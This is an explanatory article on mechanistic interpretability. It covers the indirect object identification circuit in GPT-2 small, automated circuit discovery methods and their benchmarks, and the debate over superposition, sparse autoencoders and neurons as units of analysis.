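| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly copy names if the Name Movers are missing |

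All these steps happen in a single run of the model, before a decoding procedure picks the next token. By layer 6, the residual stream at the second "John" holds the information that this name has occurred before. In layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads move that information to the position of "to", where the Name Movers use it in layers 9 and 10. The intermediate results are vectors at particular positions in the prompt, not written text such as "John appears twice".

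### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers by accident. They removed all three Name Movers to check that they hadn't overlooked any similar heads, and the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They then repeated the path patching with the Name Movers removed and chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects that weren't already in another class.

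Four of these eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers even when nothing is missing. Two others copy both names about equally, one favours "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers included heads with an effect of at least 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

Compensation like this is a general problem for finding circuits by removing parts, because it makes important parts look unimportant. Researchers who only removed the Name Movers and looked at the output could easily have concluded that these heads barely mattered.

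### Why some heads favour the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers help the model hedge, since confident mistakes produce a high loss in training. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. They found that when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". Head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

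The researchers tested this account by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. So the head suppresses copying in general rather than specialising in indirect objects. This usually helps, but in this task the copied name is correct.

The model recovers partly because its spare copiers take over, but copy suppression also explains part of the compensation. When the Name Movers are missing, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads.

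### How much of the behaviour does the circuit recover?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the corrupted prompts. The average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's performance. They counted each head only at the position where it works, which makes the circuit 1.1 percent of all combinations of a head and a token position.

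The 87 percent measures only the choice between two names. The averages came from prompts with the same template, so they still contained information about the grammar, including that a name should come next. The circuit therefore doesn't explain how the model predicts that the next word is a name.

The score also doesn't always rise as the circuit becomes more accurate. With the two negative heads left out, the circuit's lead was 4.07, which is higher than the whole model's. Including them brought the score below 100 percent, but they belong in the circuit because they affect the answer in the real model. (Wang and colleagues also checked for missing and unnecessary heads, and the circuit failed their hardest test for missing ones.)

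The largest omission is the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them changed the lead from 3.56 to −1.1. The MLPs must be doing something essential that the diagram of 26 heads doesn't show. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John".

### Would another search have found the same heads?

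Zhang and Nanda tried to find the same circuit with ordinary activation patching, one head at a time. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, only one of the three Name Movers, and neither of the main Duplicate Token Heads. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, they found all three Name Movers with almost every version of the method.

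Every head that Zhang and Nanda list as important with the first kind of corruption was already in the circuit. But using only one kind of corrupted prompt would have produced a very incomplete circuit. They conclude that finding all of it required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Because that work is slow, other researchers set out to automate the search.

A different search might also have produced a different circuit, since Chen and colleagues found several other subgraphs that perform the same task. The task doesn't require 26 heads either, since Adhikari's tiny model solved a simplified version with two.

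### When both names are repeated

If the model crosses out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives her something. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

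This supports the account, but the model still chose correctly in 77 percent of cases where crossing out repeated names leaves no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 similar prompts. The model's average lead was 2.12, and the isolated circuit surprisingly did better, at 2.72. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit led by 3.17 and the model by only 1.23.

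The circuit's advantage came from the way researchers isolate it. Its Duplicate Token Heads receive information only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. Ablating everything else keeps these heads from detecting the second "Mary", so the circuit can only rule out "John". In the intact model, the same heads also respond to the second "Mary", which makes the choice harder.

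Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit for the new prompts from scratch. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus 10 edges carrying information from the second "Mary". This circuit's lead was 1.62, about 77 percent of the model's. The list of heads carried over to the new prompts much better than the three-step description of what they do. The model weighs the two repeated names against each other instead of simply deleting every repeated name, and one previous-token head seems to favour whichever name came first.

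### Explaining the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small also makes occasional mistakes on the original task, and a full account of its mechanism should reproduce them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 mistakes from 100,000 prompts. With the other heads set to their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15 percent of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's mistakes, the circuit gave the correct name.

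The researchers then searched for missing heads that would reproduce the mistakes. They added heads at 63 more positions. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75 percent of the mistakes, compared with 14 percent for the original circuit, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 percent, so the improvement wasn't just due to the circuit's size.

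Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 137 mistakes that only the larger circuit reproduced, and replaced the information from the object word, such as "bone", with that from "snack". In 107 cases, the circuit switched to the right name. Much of this effect went through the S-Inhibition Heads. The object sometimes determines which name GPT-2 small chooses, even though it should have no bearing on who receives it and has no role in the original account.

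## How is a circuit found automatically?

Automatic methods narrow a model's graph down to the edges needed for a task. Researchers still choose the task, the prompts, the measure of success and the graph. Even GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to test each one, so every method needs a shortcut.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) states the search as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the circuit whose output is closest to the whole model's, using at most a given share of the model's edges. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the model's probability for a token and *q* is the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of "Mary" while the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" a probability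 of one half each, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Removing one edge at a time

The most direct shortcut is to test each edge once. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm for this called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It takes clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ:

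1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and work through its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Remove the edge permanently if KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

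Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit's divergence is 0.200. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.204, an increase smaller than τ, but keeps the edge if removing it would raise the divergence to 0.230. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any two-digit number above 17 makes sense. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

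The threshold rule has some weaknesses. It compares each removal with the current circuit, so small increases in divergence can add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.004 would raise it by 4 in total. The order of testing can matter too. If either of two edges can supply a name, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case.

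ACDC also tends to miss components that push the model away from the right answer. With logit difference as the metric on the indirect object task, it didn't recover the Negative Name Movers, because removing those heads improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. The results also depended on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the exact circuit when it replaced them with zero.

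The other problem is that ACDC is slow, because it has to run the model separately for each edge. Bhaskar and colleagues needed more than five hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, to run it on GPT-2 small with 200 examples of the indirect object task.

### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids these separate runs by estimating what patching would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this formula for an edge from component *u* to component *v*:

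change in *M* ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

Here *M* is the measure of success, such as the logit difference, and *z* and *z*′ are *u*'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient *g*, measured on the clean prompt, is the rate at which *M* changes when the input to *v* changes slightly. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives all the gradients at once. EAP therefore needs only two forward runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the graph has. Researchers rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top *k*. EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 examples that took ACDC over five hours.

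Syed and colleagues found that EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand, although ACDC with KL divergence did better on one of their three tasks. EAP did well even though its estimates of patching effects weren't very accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects (*R*² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what remains.

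Comparing a circuit with one that a person found is also a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. On prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", the circuits EAP found were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP, and many of their heads received nothing from any other part of the circuit. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left after the researchers removed these disconnected parts.

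### An edge that the gradient misses

A gradient describes only small changes, while patching usually makes a large one. Suppose an edge carries a single number, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" equals that number, capped at 2. Two neurons can produce this cap if one outputs the number, the other outputs any excess over 2, and the model subtracts the second output from the first. The edge carries 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

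Patching the edge directly reduces the lead from 2 to 0, so its true effect is −2. But on the clean prompt, changing the value slightly from 4 leaves the lead at 2, so the gradient is 0. EAP therefore gives the edge a score of (0 − 4) × 0 = 0, even though the entire lead depends on it.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with integrated gradients, an existing technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the corrupted and clean prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients:

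change in *M* ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) × the sum of the gradients at *m* blends

With *m* = 5, the value they chose, the blends are one fifth clean, two fifths clean and so on up to the clean prompt itself. If the number on the edge rises in step with the blend, the example works out as follows:

| Clean share of the blend | Number on the edge | Lead of "Mary" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
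| 2/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3/5 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 3.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5/5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4, so the EAP-IG score is (0 − 4) × 0.4 = −1.6, which is close to the true effect of −2. More steps would bring it closer. Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the measure. Plain EAP can't rank edges this way because, on the clean prompt, the divergence from the intact model is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

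On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The improvement was largest for verb agreement and for naming categories, as in "diamonds, and other gems". But on the indirect object task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 percent of the model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80 percent.

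EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, and they picked out more of the 50 or so most important edges, though they weren't consistently closer to the true values. Picking out the important edges seems to be what matters for a small circuit, since most of the 32,491 edges do almost nothing.

### Learning a mask over the edges

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG score edges one at a time, but the effect of removing one edge can depend on which others are present. Mask-based methods instead use training to adjust all the edges together. Chang and Bergen did much the same with individual weights when looking for bigram subnetworks.

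In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model and give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. A mask of 0.7 means the receiving component gets 0.7 times the clean value plus 0.3 times the corrupted value. Training adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the whole model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges towards a target. After training, they round each mask to 0 or 1. They also give each node a mask that can close all its outgoing edges, because the search had trouble reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone.

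They compared the methods on the indirect object task, with circuits that all left out about 96.6 percent of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

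Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. The comparison didn't include EAP-IG, so it shows only that the simplest gradient estimate is weak.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, on logic problems such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25 percent, against 82 percent for the full model. When it gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25 percent, against 89.25 percent for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, so the model probably solves the problems similarly under both prompts. The search used 32 H100 chips, because the method has to store each component's output separately instead of adding the outputs into one stream. The researchers examined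 only a small region of the resulting circuit by hand, and they think fully interpreting it is still very difficult.

DiscoGP is a stricter mask-based method, from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) by Yu, Niu and colleagues. It can mask weights as well as edges, and it sets whatever it removes to zero. (The researchers later named the resulting subgraphs sheaves.) Its training combines three aims:

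loss = faithfulness loss + *λ*₁ × completeness loss + *λ*₂ × sparsity loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit alone gives the same answer as the full model. The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model can't distinguish between the possible answers. The sparsity loss is low when few masks are open. During training, each mask is exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs, but the gradient is computed as if it were a number in between, so training can still adjust it.

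On the indirect object task, DiscoGP's circuit kept 2.03 percent of the edges and 1.79 percent of the weights and chose the right name every time. When everything outside it was set to zero, ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that patching is too lenient a test because an edge's values on the clean and corrupted prompts were nearly identical. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of values was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

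This isn't entirely fair to ACDC, which searched for a circuit that works when the other edges carry ordinary values. Prompts that differ in one name should give similar activations, and patching is meant to remove only the difference between them.

As with Chang and Bergen's search, training a mask can produce a subgraph that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running several searches on a network after resetting its trained weights. An older mask method could still reduce the divergence on this network, especially when it replaced activations with zero. They took this as a sign that such methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

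Most of these methods also need corrupted prompts that suit the task. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching for the parts of the network that carry the information needed for the answer. It reports smaller and more faithful circuits on the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested their methods on different tasks with different scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each circuit *C*, the benchmark computes

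*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the model. A method has to supply circuits at sizes from 0.1 percent of the edges upwards, and the benchmark turns the curve of *f* against size into two scores. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

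If a method's circuits had an *f* of 1.4 at every size, their CPR would be 1.4 and their CMD 0.4. The first score is better than a perfect copy of the model would get, and the second is worse. A circuit can have an *f* above 1 if it leaves out components such as the Negative Name Movers. CPR is therefore useful for finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is the better guide to how the model behaves.

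EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. On the indirect object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It did less well on the harder science questions, where its CMD was 0.22 in Llama. Patching every edge individually, which EAP-IG only approximates, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to use fewer examples because exact patching is slow, and even exact effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

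A method could get a good (low) CMD score even if its smallest circuits, the ones people would want to study, were poor, because the area depends mainly on large circuits. Circuit sizes above 20 percent of the edges account for 80 percent of the area, whereas Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1 or 2 percent of the edges.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit. The score for this model, called AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs scored 0.81, the standard version scored 0.71, and exact patching scored only 0.28.

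### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, this method reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but both had a CMD of 0.03. The gain in CPR therefore came from circuits that favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

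Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the data and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. CMD improved slightly on the indirect object task in GPT-2 and Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it got much worse, rising from 0.14 to 0.45. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. On the indirect object task, this method's CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen. None of the new methods was consistently better than EAP-IG across models and tasks.

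More recent work tries to account for interactions between components. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares JuntaLearner with a rival method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, so the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two methods.

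### Searching for a different kind of circuit

Most automatic methods treat an edge as either in the circuit at every token position or out of it. In hand-built circuits, a component can matter at one particular word, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that ignoring position can distort the ranking of edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and looks useless. An edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, summing scores across positions before taking absolute values changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges, compared with 3.9 percent from changing only the data sample.

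The position-aware method extends EAP to score each edge separately at each position, and adds edges that run between positions through attention heads. Prompts of different lengths don't line up word by word, so the researchers label stretches of text by their role. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject in "The … lasted from". A language model can do the labelling. On the Greater-Than task, position-aware circuits had far fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful. This comparison counts an ordinary edge once for every position where it operates.

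*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches for the heads, MLPs and edges behind a model's answer to a single prompt. This is harder than finding a circuit for a whole task, because averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise in the gradients. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits that EAP-IG found for single indirect object prompts recovered less than 50 percent of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size for the whole task recovered about 65 percent. In a Llama model with 386,713 edges, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of them to do better than a random selection on astronomy questions.

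The usual faithfulness score also breaks down on single questions, because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted results, which may be tiny. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives the circuit more than 2, as if it had recovered over twice the model's performance. Wu and Barez instead use

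1 − the smaller of 1 and |model − circuit| / |model − corrupted model|

which is 0 here, because the circuit is further from the model than the corrupted result is.

They also noticed that searching on a paraphrase sometimes finds a good circuit for the original question when searching on the question itself fails, so they generate many candidates and keep the best one. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, circuits with 1.3 percent of the edges recovered about 60 percent of the model's performance on average. This shows that small circuits for single answers exist. But picking the best of many candidates on the same question favours chance matches, and a single question provides no separate data for checking them.

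All these methods start from scratch for each model and task. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) instead train a graph neural network, which updates its description of each part of a graph using messages from neighbouring parts. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains on many pairs of models and tasks with known circuits, then predicts which edges belong to the circuit in pairs it hasn't seen. On 16 such pairs, its best version had a median AUROC of 0.902, close to EAP-IG's 0.910 but below ACDC's 0.959. Without the messages between neighbours, the median fell to 0.825, so the graph's connections help predict which edges belong to the circuit.

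The 0.902 figure is the best of 14 versions, so it is probably a little too high. The method also needs known circuits to learn from. Researchers can build small transformers with known circuits, but they have no comparable set of known circuits for ordinary language models, and it is unclear how well the predictions would carry over to those models.

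## What should count as the parts of a circuit?

An automatic search can only build a circuit from the parts researchers give it. In most work on GPT-2 small, those parts are whole attention heads and MLPs. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so a circuit that includes an MLP includes all of them, even if the task needs only a few. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, for example, worked well with about 200 neurons per MLP. Similarly, some heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads, and a diagram with such a head as a node doesn't show which role matters for the task.

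Smaller parts give a more precise circuit, but the result depends on which parts researchers choose. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of parts in Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like", not "likes". They ranked the parts by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers in the MLPs' outputs.

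Both kinds of circuit describe the same MLPs, but each neuron can write to all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, so one important neuron can make thousands of output numbers important. Arora and colleagues also suspect a deeper reason is that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, while nothing comparable happens to the individual numbers in its output.

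### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020, Olah and colleagues used neurons as the parts of their first circuits. Many researchers later stopped using neurons this way because so many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether it might detect something cats and cars have in common, but rejected the idea because images optimised to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

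Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't examine these separately.

### The superposition hypothesis

Olah and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Their evidence was a circuit in which a car detector passes its signal to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The car detector responded only to cars, so the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. This made the mixing look useful instead of accidental. They suggested that mixing frees neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

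The hypothesis relies on the fact that a vector of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions that are exactly at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Even two numbers can hold three features if only one is present at a time. Suppose "car" is the direction (1, 0), "dog" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" is (−0.5, −0.87). A car of strength 2 gives the vector (2, 0). To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies the vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 2 for "car" and −1 for each of the others, and if the neurons set negative numbers to zero, the readings are exactly right. If a car and a dog of strength 2 appear together, the vector is (1, 1.74), and each reads as about 1 instead of 2.

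Longer vectors have room for many more features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 1 means identical. If 100 other features are active at the same strength as the one being read, their overlaps add up to a typical error of √100 × 0.016, or about 0.16. With 4,096 others active, the error would be about as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active on any one input.

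Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the directions are exactly at right angles.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to recover them before they can draw a circuit. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the same kind of second network that revealed additional curve detectors in InceptionV1. It turns a vector of activations *h* into a much longer vector *z*, with one entry for each learned feature, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard equations:

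*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on *z*)

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices *W* and the vectors *b*. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The penalty, often the sum of the entries of *z*, discourages the use of many features at once, and α sets its strength.

The example with three features shows why the penalty is necessary. The vector (2, 0) equals 2 × "car", but it also equals 3 × "car" + 1 × "dog" + 1 × "boat", because the three directions add up to zero. Both descriptions have a reconstruction error of zero. With α = 0.1, the first has a penalty of 0.2 and the second has a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the description that uses only "car".

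Sparse autoencoders seem to separate some polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that they split several such neurons in that network into parts with clearer meanings. Researchers then began using the features these autoencoders learn as the nodes of circuits in language models.

The main drawback is that *ĥ* is only an approximation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit needs sparse autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Researchers can add back whatever the reconstruction missed as an "error term", but then the circuit includes a node that nobody can interpret.

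Learned features can also have unclear boundaries. A broad feature may split into several narrow ones, or fail to respond in cases where a more specific feature responds instead. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether learned features are needed to get small circuits. At first, neurons did somewhat worse than features from sparse autoencoders. The researchers closed the gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a method that holds attention patterns and certain other nonlinear quantities fixed while it computes gradients. Around 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, then reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those neurons removed almost as much of the preference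 as ablating all neurons.

A small circuit may still be hard to read. This task also depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that learned features still score higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. But it identifies many learned features that just track one neuron, so some of what researchers found with these tools was available in the original network.

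Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. He argues that researchers misread both famous examples from InceptionV1. He says that no later neuron recovers the car signal and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both contain. He and his co-authors ruled out this sort of shared property in 2020.

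His broader evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, neurons in the smaller versions should combine more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car rather than one. This is a better argument than the reinterpretation of one circuit, although it depends on his judgement of which things are related.

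Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By comparison, a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

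Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations researchers include. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers might count these as one job because they share a theme, or as several if they define a job more strictly.

### Goodfire's tests of neurons

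Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave these claims more support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the many small MLPs are called experts. They first ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each run. This raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from a small number of strong activations.

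Next, they traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This test is more useful for circuit research than a list of texts that activate a neuron, because two texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation.

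Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in ordinary language, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
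- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" might be enough to distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones. The simulation is a harder test, since it requires the right values at the right tokens, but it covers only strong activations. The study also found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

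### Support and criticism

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written while on a research programme at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, although these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

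*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. They were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

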